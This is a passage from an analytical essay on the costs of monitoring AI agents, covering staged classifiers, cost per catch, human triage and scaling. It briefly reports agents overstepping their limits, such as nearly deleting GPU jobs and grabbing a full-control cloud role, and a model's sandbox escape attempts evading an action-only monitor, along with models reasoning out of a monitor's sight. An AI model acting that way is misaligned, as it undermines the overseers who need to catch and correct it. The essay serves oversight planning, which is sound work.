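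| Test cases per monitor | Small monitor: recall | Small monitor: cost per catch | Frontier monitor: recall | Frontier monitor: cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 46–72% | $1,470–$2,280 | 67–89% | $1,810–$2,390 |
| 1,000 | 57–63% | $1,680–$1,860 | 77–82% | $1,950–$2,070 |

With 52 cases, the cost ranges overlap so much that either monitor could be cheaper per catch. With 1,000 cases, the small monitor is clearly cheaper per catch, and the frontier monitor clearly catches more. Few companies will ever have 1,000 real incidents to test on, so most of the cases would have to be planted. Running both monitors on the same cases makes the comparison fairer, because neither gets an easier set.

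## Combining monitors and pricing the next catch

A company can use the small monitor and the frontier monitor together. In staged monitoring, the small monitor checks every action and passes only the suspicious ones to the frontier monitor. This usually costs much less than running the frontier monitor on everything, but each stage misses some incidents.

### The staged-monitoring formula

Let *c*₁ be what the cheap monitor costs per action, *c*₂ what the expensive one costs, and *e* the share of actions that the cheap monitor passes on. Then

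cost per action = *c*₁ + *ec*₂

The pair catches an incident only if both monitors flag it. If the cheap monitor flags a share *r*₁ of all incidents, and the expensive one flags a share *r*₂ of those it receives, recall is *r*₁*r*₂. False positive rates multiply the same way. The fast check in Claude Code's classifier flags 93.4% of overeager actions and the full system blocks 83%, so the slower check must block 83/93.4, or 89%, of the overeager actions that reach it. It blocks only about 5% of the harmless actions that reach it.

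When incidents are rare, *e* is almost equal to the cheap monitor's false positive rate. At one incident in 10,000 actions, Claude Code's fast check would escalate about 85,100 of every million actions, and all but 93 of those would be harmless, so doubling the number of incidents would hardly change the cost.

Cunningham and colleagues give enough detail about an intermediate version of Anthropic's weapons filters to check the formula. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the large one costs 1 unit per conversation, the pair costs 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The small classifier's share is 0.333/0.433, or 77%, the same figure the paper reports.

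The reported savings fit the formula less well. The redesign cut costs by a factor of 5.4, and a newer large classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.8 for staging and everything else. The formula gives 1/0.433, or 2.3. Perhaps the small classifier cost somewhat more than a third.

The small classifier accounts for 77% of the bill, so a company saves most by making that stage cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe and added a second probe to the later stage. The new system cost an eighth as much as the old one.

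Staging can also cost more than using the stronger monitor alone when the two monitors are different models. In the earlier task of 100 actions, suppose Haiku 5.5 checks every action without writing out its reasoning, for 47 cents in total, and passes every tenth action to Fable 5.2. If Fable's stored copy of the record expires between checks, Fable has to reread the whole record each time, and monitoring the task costs about $9.50, compared with $5.98 for Fable to check all 100 actions with caching. If the stored copy lasts between checks, the staged version costs about $2.85. The price *c*₂ therefore has to be the price of an occasional check, not the per-action price of continuous monitoring.

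Claude Code avoids this problem because both checks use the same model and nearly the same prompt. According to Anthropic, only the final instruction differs, so the slower check can reuse almost all the text the fast one has already processed.

The recall formula can also mislead when the cheap monitor flags the right session for the wrong reason. *StepShield* tested a filter with 847 pattern-matching rules that flagged 86% of the sessions in which an agent went rogue. Over three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, and only 23% of its detections came within three steps after the first harmful step. An expensive monitor that checked only the step that triggered the first alert would rightly dismiss most of these alerts. The pair might then catch about 20% of rogue sessions (0.86 × 0.23), unless the filter raised another alert later.

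### The sixth stool test

Staging saves money by giving up some catches. A company needs to know what those catches would have cost, and it can't work that out from the average cost per catch. The best-known demonstration of this comes from cancer screening.

In the early 1970s the American Cancer Society recommended six stool tests in a row for hidden blood, a sign of colon cancer. In *What Do We Gain from the Sixth Stool Guaiac?* (1975), Neuhauser and Lewicki calculated what each test would add in a population of 10,000. Baker (1999) explains the steps in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*. About 72 of the 10,000 people have cancer, and each test detects 11 out of 12 cancers. Anyone who tests positive gets an X-ray of the bowel, and everyone else takes the next test. The results below come from *Health Economics for Prescribers Lecture 3*, which reproduces the study's tables.

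| Number of tests | Average cost per cancer found | Cancers added by the last test | Cost per added cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,175 | 65.9 | $1,175 |
| 2 | $1,507 | 5.5 | $5,492 |
| 3 | $1,811 | 0.46 | $49,150 |
| 4 | $2,059 | 0.04 | $469,534 |
| 5 | $2,268 | 0.003 | $4,724,695 |
| 6 | $2,451 | 0.0003 | $47,107,214 |

The sixth test costs only $13,190 for the whole population, but almost no cancers are left for it to find. Baker puts a person's chance of benefiting from it at about 1 in 38 million. The average cost per cancer doesn't show this because it divides the cost of all six tests by all 72 cancers, and the first test found 66 of those. According to Baker, the American Cancer Society recommended fewer tests after the study appeared.

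Economists were still arguing about the result 15 years later. In *The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 million that never was*, Brown and Burrows (1990) rejected the famous figure. In the same issue of the *Journal of Health Economics*, Gatsonis (1990), in *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test*, thought it was time to move on.

The figure is fragile because it assumes that a cancer missed by one test has the same 11-in-12 chance of detection on the next. *Impact of systematic false-negative test results* describes 184 cancer patients who took a newer kind of stool test on three days. The first day's test detected 125 of the cancers. If the misses had been independent, about 6 patients would have tested negative all three times, but 17 did. The best explanation was that about 8% of the cancers never bleed, so repeating the test would not find them.

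If the test in the 1975 calculation had performed like the newer one, it would have missed the same 8% of cancers every time and found 74% of the others on each try. The sixth test would then have found about 0.06 more cancers, because a weaker test leaves more for later tests to find. At the same price per test, each additional cancer found would have cost about $220,000 instead of $47 million. That is still about 80 times the average cost per cancer found, so the argument against using averages doesn't depend on the exact figure.

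Running the same AI monitor several times on the same record can catch an incident that the monitor missed by chance. It probably won't help much when the monitor consistently treats an instruction such as "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history.

### Ten more catches from Claude Code's classifier

Anthropic could catch more incidents with Claude Code's classifier by dropping the slower check and blocking everything the fast check flags. The table shows what this would cost for a million actions with 100 incidents, using the error rates from Anthropic's tests. The costs per alert are still assumed to be five cents for an agent's retry and $10 for an analyst's time.

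| | Both checks | Fast check alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 4,083 | 85,085 | 81,002 |
| Incidents caught | 83 | 93.4 | 10.4 |
| Alerts per catch | 49 | 911 | 7,789 |
| Cost per catch if the agent retries | $2.50 | $46 | $389 |
| Cost per catch if an analyst reads each alert | $492 | $9,110 | $77,890 |

The fast check alone averages about 910 alerts per catch, but each of the ten catches it adds comes with about 7,800 alerts. If an analyst had to read them, catching one more overeager action would cost $77,890, which few companies would pay. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads only to a retry, so each added catch costs $389, which looks like a fair price for stopping an agent from deleting something important. Dropping the slower check would also save a few hundred dollars in computing.

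But the retry price is too low when false alarms are this common. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control back to the user, and in an unattended run it ends the process. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions with both checks, but after only about 235 with the fast check alone. If each interruption costs $10 of somebody's time and sessions are long enough to reach the limit, the price of an added catch rises to as much as $4,300. Users who get tired of the blocks might also switch the classifier off.

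The ten added catches are themselves uncertain. They come from a difference of about five cases in a test of 52.

### People as a backup

Asking users to approve every action that the classifier allows would add little. In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, Anthropic found only 6 that the classifier missed and people refused.

At five seconds each, answering 10,000 prompts, one of them for an incident, costs $833, as before. The chance that the user catches the incident and the classifier doesn't is 6/1,053, or 0.57%, so each added catch costs

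$833 / 0.0057 ≈ $146,000

Users would have to answer about 1.75 million prompts for that one catch, more than a year of full-time work. Because 6 is a small number, chance alone could plausibly put the price anywhere from about $68,000 to $440,000.

At the earlier price for Sonnet 5.5, running the classifier on 10,000 actions costs about $15, plus $2 for retries. The classifier alone catches 89% of incidents, at about $19 each. Adding people would raise the share caught by only one percentage point, to 90%, and the average cost to about $950 per catch. That average again makes the arrangement look reasonable, because it is far less than the $6,100 that a catch costs with people alone.

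People added few catches, partly because they tended to refuse the same commands as the classifier. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have added about 16 catches instead of 6. When the second monitor is a backup, money spent on catching the same incidents again is wasted. Overlap is less of a problem in a staged system, where both monitors must flag an incident for it to count as a catch, so agreement between them raises recall.

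Real users might do better than the testers because they know their own projects. But even if they caught half of what the classifier missed, each additional catch would cost about $15,000, because they would still have to read thousands of harmless commands to find it.

### When to stop adding monitoring

Baker's rule for the stool tests is to choose the highest number of tests at which the last one still costs less per detection than a detection is worth. For agents, let *v* be the value of one more catch, which is the harm it averts plus whatever the company learns from it. A company should keep adding monitoring as long as

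extra cost / extra catches < *v*

To apply this to several monitors, a company can use the method in *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening* (Graves, McKinnon and colleagues, 2005). The company lists its options in order of cost, drops any that cost more and catch less than another, and compares each remaining option with the next cheaper one. Graves and colleagues applied this method to an Australian study that had used average costs to recommend colonoscopies, and concluded that following the recommendation would waste between A$17 million and A$87 million a year.

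Here are three options from earlier examples, again for a million actions and 100 incidents. The frontier monitor is the version that raises as many false alarms as the small one.

| | Monthly cost | Catches | Average cost per catch | Cost per added catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | $1,200 | 10 | $120 | $120 |
| Small monitor | $106,060 | 60 | $1,768 | $2,097 |
| Frontier monitor | $160,590 | 80 | $2,007 | $2,727 |

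If a catch is worth $2,500, the company should buy the small monitor rather than the frontier monitor. The frontier monitor's average cost per catch is only $2,007, but the 20 catches it adds over the small monitor cost $2,727 each, which is more than they are worth. If it raised half as many false alarms, it would cost $110,595 in all and those 20 catches would cost $227 each, so the company should buy it instead of the small monitor.

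The hard part is estimating *v*. An agent at Anthropic nearly deleted training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. If 500 GPUs at $3 an hour had each lost 100 hours of work (all assumed figures), the damage would have been $150,000. Another Anthropic agent was asked for read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. That mistake might have done no damage, or it might have let an intruder take everything, so the value of catching it depends on a guess about the odds.

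For severe incidents, it helps to write the rule per action. If a monitor costs *c* per action and raises recall by Δ*r*, it is worth buying when

*c* < *p* × Δ*r* × *v*

where *p* is the incident rate. Only the product of *p* and *v* matters, so an incident that is a thousand times rarer and a thousand times more harmful justifies the same monitoring budget. The price per catch can then be enormous.

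For example, suppose one action in 100 million leaks a company's entire source code, costing it $20 million. At a million actions a month, that would happen about once in eight years. A monitor that catches 30% of these leaks is worth up to $60,000 a month, which is about what it costs to have Fable check every action. At that price, the company would spend about $20 million for each leak caught, and would catch one every 28 years. In nearly every year it would spend $720,000 and catch nothing, so a manager who judged the monitor by its cost per catch would cancel it. The manager might be right, because the case for the monitor depends on an estimated rate of one in 100 million, which nobody can measure.

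By the same rule, human backup that costs 8 cents a prompt and adds 0.57% recall is worth paying for only if the average agent action would do more than about $15 of harm without any monitoring. If a company's agents are that dangerous, it should probably turn them off.

The value *v* also includes the damage from any repeats that a first catch helps prevent. Suppose an incident does $2,000 of damage, and the first one reveals a fault that would have caused 20 more. Catching the first is worth up to $42,000, provided the company wouldn't have found the fault otherwise. After the company fixes the fault, it learns very little from another catch of the same kind, so it should pay more to search for new kinds of failure than to catch a few more of a kind it already understands.

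Baker also objects that counting only detected cases leaves out the value people place on avoiding risk, as when they buy insurance. A stool test slightly lowers the risk for everyone who takes it, not just for the few whose cancer it finds. Similarly, a small company may sensibly pay more for monitoring than the expected damage if one leaked database could bankrupt it. A large company that could absorb the loss has less reason to.

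### Which alerts to read first

The stopping rule also applies to single alerts. An alert that costs *t* to read is worth reading when the chance that it is an incident, multiplied by *v*, exceeds *t*. If an alert costs $10 to read and a catch is worth $2,000, the chance must exceed 1 in 200.

To estimate that chance, a company needs to know how much more often incidents produce this kind of alert than harmless actions do. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

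*L* = share of incidents that produce the alert / share of harmless actions that produce it

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an alert is an incident equal the odds for an average action multiplied by *L*. If one action in 10,000 is an incident, the odds for an average action are 1 to 9,999. The table applies this rule to the three possible results of Claude Code's two checks, assuming analysts read the actions at a cost of $10 each.

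| Result | Share of incidents | Share of harmless actions | *L* | Actions read per incident | Cost per incident found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks flag it | 83% | 0.4% | 208 | 49 | $490 |
| Fast check flags it, slower check clears it | 10.4% | 8.1% | 1.3 | 7,800 | $77,900 |
| Fast check clears it | 6.6% | 91.5% | 0.07 | 138,600 | $1.4 million |

An action that the slower check has cleared is only about 1.3 times as likely to be an incident as an action picked at random, so reading the 81,000 ignored alerts would be hardly more productive than reading random actions. Reading actions that the fast check has cleared is useful for estimating how many incidents the classifier misses, but it is a very inefficient way to catch them.

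The ratio also helps explain why people make a poor backup to the classifier. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts, so a refusal is roughly 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for an ordinary one. Testers refused 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, which lowers the ratio to about 1.7. These ratios are rough because they compare testers with everyday users, but they suggest that a company learns little from a refusal once the classifier has allowed the command.

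A monitor's score is a poor substitute for the likelihood ratio. If a monitor rates every command that deletes a file 9 out of 10 for danger, and agents delete files all day, a 9 is very weak evidence of an incident. A company can estimate the ratio by comparing how often the monitor raises an alert on planted incidents with how often it does so on ordinary actions. To combine alerts from two monitors, the company can multiply their ratios only if the monitors err independently, and the classifier and the testers did not.

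When incidents differ in severity, the company should rank alerts by the chance of an incident multiplied by *v*, divided by the cost of reading the alert. Suppose one kind of alert flags the possible deletion of somebody's scratch files by an agent. These deletions happen once in 10,000 actions, *L* is 200 and a catch is worth $200. About one alert in 50 is correct, so reading one is worth about $4. Another kind flags a possible leak of customer records, which happens once in 100,000 actions. Its *L* is only 20, but a catch is worth $500,000. One alert in 5,000 is correct, so reading one is worth $100. If reading an alert costs $10, analysts should read all the leak alerts and none of the deletion alerts, even though the deletion alerts are correct 100 times as often.

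## How the costs grow with the number of agents

If a company adds agents and nothing else changes, its oversight costs grow almost in proportion. The cost per catch falls slightly because the fixed costs are spread over more catches. The table shows this for the first example company. Its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and one in 10,000 agent actions is an incident.

| Actions per month | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
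|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | $122,890 | $1,048,900 | $10,309,000 |
| Catches | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Fixed cost per catch | $222 | $22 | $2 |
| Examination and triage per catch | $1,143 | $1,143 | $1,143 |
| **Cost per catch** | **$1,365** | **$1,165** | **$1,145** |

When volume grows a hundredfold, the total cost of oversight grows 84-fold and the cost per caught incident falls by 16%. Nearly all of that saving comes from the first tenfold increase, and further growth cannot bring the cost per caught incident below $1,143. To go lower, the company needs cheaper examination, fewer false alarms, cheaper triage or better recall.

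### How fast agent use is growing

At some organizations, a hundredfold increase could happen within months. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values OpenAI researchers' use of agents at the prices outside customers pay. At one doubling a month, use grows tenfold in a little over three months and a hundredfold in under seven. OpenAI reports that the median research employee's AI tools produced 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department.

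Most companies' use of agents will probably grow more slowly than OpenAI's, because OpenAI makes the agents its staff use. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in about nine months. More than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, so the number of agents can grow faster than the number of people supervising them.

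The research group Epoch AI estimates that the number of agents in the world could soon reach an upper bound of nearly 2 billion, assuming they all run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### Cheaper tokens and longer records

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, answering a science question at one level of accuracy cost 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

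Other estimates differ, but all are large. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, while an earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows with age, from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% two years later. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for market costs, and none of the five benchmarks tests monitoring.

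A 13-fold price cut would save the example company only about $20 per catch, because its monitor already costs just a fifth of a cent per action. A company with an expensive monitor would save much more. For the earlier frontier monitor that raised as many false alarms as the small one, the same cut would lower the cost per catch from $2,007 to about $1,317.

The company gets the full saving, though, only if it keeps a monitor of the same quality while its agents improve. If it upgrades the monitor whenever it upgrades the agents, it may keep paying frontier prices. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. Lower unit prices also don't mean lower total spending, as developers' own bills show. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the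 third quarter of 2026 alone.

Longer tasks also reduce the savings. According to Johnston and colleagues, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Fable 5.2 costs about 6 cents per action on the earlier 100-action task. On a 1,000-action task, it would cost about 24 cents per action, or $240 in total, if it could process a record of two million tokens.

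The company could keep the price at 6 cents by restarting the monitor every 100 actions. But the monitor would then lose the earlier context, and having that context raised recall in the tests by Pramod and colleagues. Long records also take people longer to read, which makes triage more expensive.

### How many reviewers the alerts require

Human triage soon becomes the largest cost when volume grows and the false positive rate doesn't improve, because wages don't fall 13-fold a year. A 3% raise matters little by itself, adding 30 cents to the $10 cost of triaging an alert.

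Suppose a large company's agents take ten million actions a day, and its monitor has the 0.4% false positive rate of Claude Code's classifier. If *N* is the number of actions per day, *f* the false positive rate, *m* the minutes per alert and *h* the productive hours in a reviewer's day, the false alarms require

reviewers = *Nfm* / (60*h*)

The monitor raises 40,000 false alerts a day, which take 3,333 hours to review at 5 minutes each. A reviewer with 6 productive hours gets through 72 alerts, so the company needs about 556 reviewers on duty every day. Each reviewer costs $89 an hour for eight paid hours, based on the full cost of a security analyst at median pay. The total is about $396,000 a day, or $9.89 per alert. If the number of actions grew a hundredfold, the company would need about 55,600 reviewers and spend over $14 billion a year on them, seven times what TikTok spends on trust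 and safety.

To keep the staff at 556, the company has to cut the false positive rate as fast as its volume grows. The rate would have to fall to 0.04% at ten times the volume and to 0.004% at a hundred times, which is one false alarm in 25,000 harmless actions.

Even that wouldn't be enough if one action in 10,000 were still an incident. A billion actions a day would include 100,000 incidents, and a monitor with 83% recall would correctly flag 83,000 of them. Reviewing those alone would take more than 1,150 people. The company would also have to make incidents rarer, or send only some of the correct alerts to reviewers.

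A single improvement in triage only delays the need for more reviewers. If an AI system correctly closed nine in ten false alerts, the company could handle the alerts with 56 reviewers instead of 556. Tenfold growth would bring the number back to 556, which would take a little over three months at OpenAI's recent pace.

Existing systems avoid this problem by sending very little to human reviewers. A false block by Claude Code's classifier usually leads only to a retry, so 40,000 of them a day would cost $2,000 at the assumed five cents each. OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or about seven a day. Even a hundred times as many would occupy only about nine reviewers. The number of incidents missed by a monitor that raises so few alerts is unknown.

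### Monitoring as a share of the agents' computing

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. If a company spends a fixed share of its AI budget on monitoring, that share determines what kind of monitor it can afford.

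As a rough comparison, if the researcher's agents run on Fable 5.2 and write 500 tokens per action, each 100-action task costs about $5.98. Having Fable check every action, with caching and 500 tokens of reasoning, costs the same. The last column uses the earlier prices for monitoring that task.

| Monitoring as a share of agent computing | Per researcher per day | Per year of 250 working days | Roughly what it buys |
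|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $24 | $6,000 | Haiku 5.5 reads each finished task once, in a batch |
| 10% | $240 | $60,000 | Haiku 5.5 checks every action |
| 100% | $2,400 | $600,000 | Fable 5.2 checks every action |

Having Fable read each finished task once in a batch would cost about $320 a day, or 13% of the cost of the agents' computing. Few companies would object to spending $24 a day on oversight for a researcher whose agents cost $2,400. Spending another $2,400 would double the researcher's AI bill and would be hard to justify unless the agents could do serious damage.

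Falling token prices don't change these percentages, because they make the agents cheaper too. The percentages shrink only if the monitor's price falls faster than the agents' or the monitor reads less. Anthropic achieved both with its weapons filters.

Reviewing false alerts may cost more than running the monitor. At $5.98 per 100 actions, $2,400 pays for about 40,000 actions a day. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, a monitor would raise 160 false alerts a day, which would take more than two full-time reviewers per researcher and cost nearly $1,600. Cutting the price of the monitor from $240 to $24 would make little difference to the total.

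### What falling recall does to the cost

If the example company's recall falls from 90% to 60%, its cost per catch rises by half, from $1,365 to $2,043. The monthly bill drops by $300, because people have 30 fewer real alerts to read. Missed incidents rise from 10 to 40.

If recall fell from 90% to 60%, a company with 100 incidents a month would catch 60 instead of 90. It could easily mistake this for good news, because it would also see 60 catches if recall had stayed the same and its agents had caused a third fewer incidents. The simplest way to tell the two apart is to plant incidents and measure how many are caught. At a hundred times the volume, the same fall in recall would raise the number of missed incidents from 1,000 a month to 4,000.

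Recent evidence suggests that some kinds of monitoring are losing recall. Monitors often read the reasoning an agent writes as it works, as well as its actions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than expected.

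The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor can learn less from a model's reasoning text when the model can work out more without writing.

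AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to actions. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That gap of at least 30 percentage points makes a drop in recall from 90% to 60% plausible for such incidents. However, AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

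The developers have reported similar changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow its reasoning. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models but said its reasoning was still legible. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers regularly publish five indicators. Two would be directly useful for estimating costs: the share of harmful behavior that gets past the monitor, and how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the actions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published some of the five, but not all.

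When agents explain less, the effect on recall depends on what the monitor reads. Claude Code's classifier never receives the agent's explanations, so it is unaffected. An overeager agent that deletes the wrong folder also still leaves the command in its record. Recall is most at risk for incidents that only the agent's reasoning would have revealed.

The cost per catch also depends on the incident rate. Better agents may cause fewer incidents per action, which would raise the cost of each catch. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that an agent with more access and higher-stakes work can do more harm when it goes wrong, so each catch may be worth more.

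### Will oversight get cheaper or dearer?

Good evidence on computing costs supports people who expect oversight to stay a small share of spending. Screening conversations for weapons requests accounts for about 1% of Anthropic's computing costs, and last year's monitor now costs a fraction of what it did. Growing volume also brings savings in triage. When thousands of agents trigger the same false alarm, one person can trace the cause and stop all the alarms, just as NCSA could have prevented a great many alerts by documenting its own scanner. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems.

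The same AISI report also supports the opposite expectation. It finds that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken, and that newer methods aren't mature enough to compensate. The experts disagreed about whether watching actions alone will be enough to prevent harm. If it isn't, companies may have to pay for stronger monitors and more human investigation just to keep their current recall. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price of completing real work includes retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected this "price of trust" to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Another asked how much of the fall in AI prices comes from investors covering AI companies' losses, since that part of the fall could reverse.

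The optimists are probably right about the cost of examining actions. They are right about the total cost only if false alarms per action fall about as fast as the number of actions grows, or if software can safely handle most alerts without a person. A company can use its own records to check whether alerts that reach people are growing as fast as actions. Falling recall is harder to notice because it leaves the total cost almost unchanged, and it does more harm because more incidents get through.

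### Full coverage or sampling by risk

A company can also examine fewer actions. It could use AISI's point about access and stakes to decide where to concentrate, since an agent that can change a live database needs more attention than one that summarizes public documents.

Suppose agents take 100 million actions a month, including 10,000 incidents, and the riskiest tenth of the actions contains 70% of the incidents. The frontier monitor costs the same as before, with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and triage costs $10 per alert. In the last row, a small monitor with a strict threshold covers the remaining actions. It raises false alarms on 0.1% of the harmless ones and catches 40% of the incidents among them. The 70% share and the small monitor's error rates are invented.

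| Arrangement | Monthly cost | Catches | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier monitor on everything | $16.06 million | 8,000 | $2,007 |
| Frontier monitor on the riskiest tenth only | $1.65 million | 5,600 | $295 |
| Frontier monitor on the riskiest tenth, strict small monitor on the rest | $3.06 million | 6,800 | $450 |

Covering only the riskiest tenth cuts the cost per catch by 85% but loses 2,400 catches a month. Adding the strict small monitor recovers half of them for about $1,170 each. Using the frontier monitor everywhere would recover the other half, at about $10,800 per catch. Unless low-risk incidents are very harmful, the mixed arrangement looks best. It still covers every action but raises far fewer alerts about those unlikely to matter.

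The weakness of any such plan is that somebody has to decide in advance which actions are risky. The agent that sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip was filling in forms on randomly chosen web pages, which many companies would have put in the low-risk group. Checking a random sample of the low-risk work helps to test the grouping. In this example, using the frontier monitor to check 1% of that work would cost about $144,000 a month and catch about 24 incidents. That is poor value at $6,000 per catch, but the sample would show the company roughly how many incidents the low-risk group contains.

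Gaps in monitoring can also let incidents go undetected. Davies and Bearman discuss the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but this monitoring wasn't running at the time. A company that leaves some work unmonitored should at least store the records so it can search them later, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts.

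### Oversight at 10 and 100 times today's volume

The scenarios below, which are not forecasts, start from the example company's million actions a month and keep its incident rate at 1 in 10,000. In the cheaper scenario, each tenfold increase in volume cuts both the price of examining an action and the false positive rate tenfold, while recall stays at 90%. In the more expensive one, the company needs a frontier monitor at 6 cents an action, recall falls to 60%, the false positive rate stays at 1%, and longer records double the time and price of triage. Both scenarios assume that reviewers work 21 days a month.

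| Scenario | Volume | Monthly bill | Reviewers | Missed incidents | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1× | $122,890 | 7 | 10 | $1,365 |
| Nothing else changes | 10× | $1.05 million | 67 | 100 | $1,165 |
| Nothing else changes | 100× | $10.3 million | 667 | 1,000 | $1,145 |
| Cheaper oversight | 10× | $131,000 | 7 | 100 | $146 |
| Cheaper oversight | 100× | $212,000 | 13 | 1,000 | $24 |
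| Dearer oversight | 10× | $2.63 million | 133 | 400 | $4,383 |
| Dearer oversight | 100× | $26.1 million | 1,331 | 4,000 | $4,353 |

If the agents' own work costs 6 cents an action, oversight at 100 times the volume adds less than 4% to their bill in the cheaper scenario and more than 400% in the more expensive one. The cheaper scenario depends on a false positive rate of 0.01%, one-fortieth of the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier, with no loss of recall. Even then, the company misses 100 times as many incidents as it does today.
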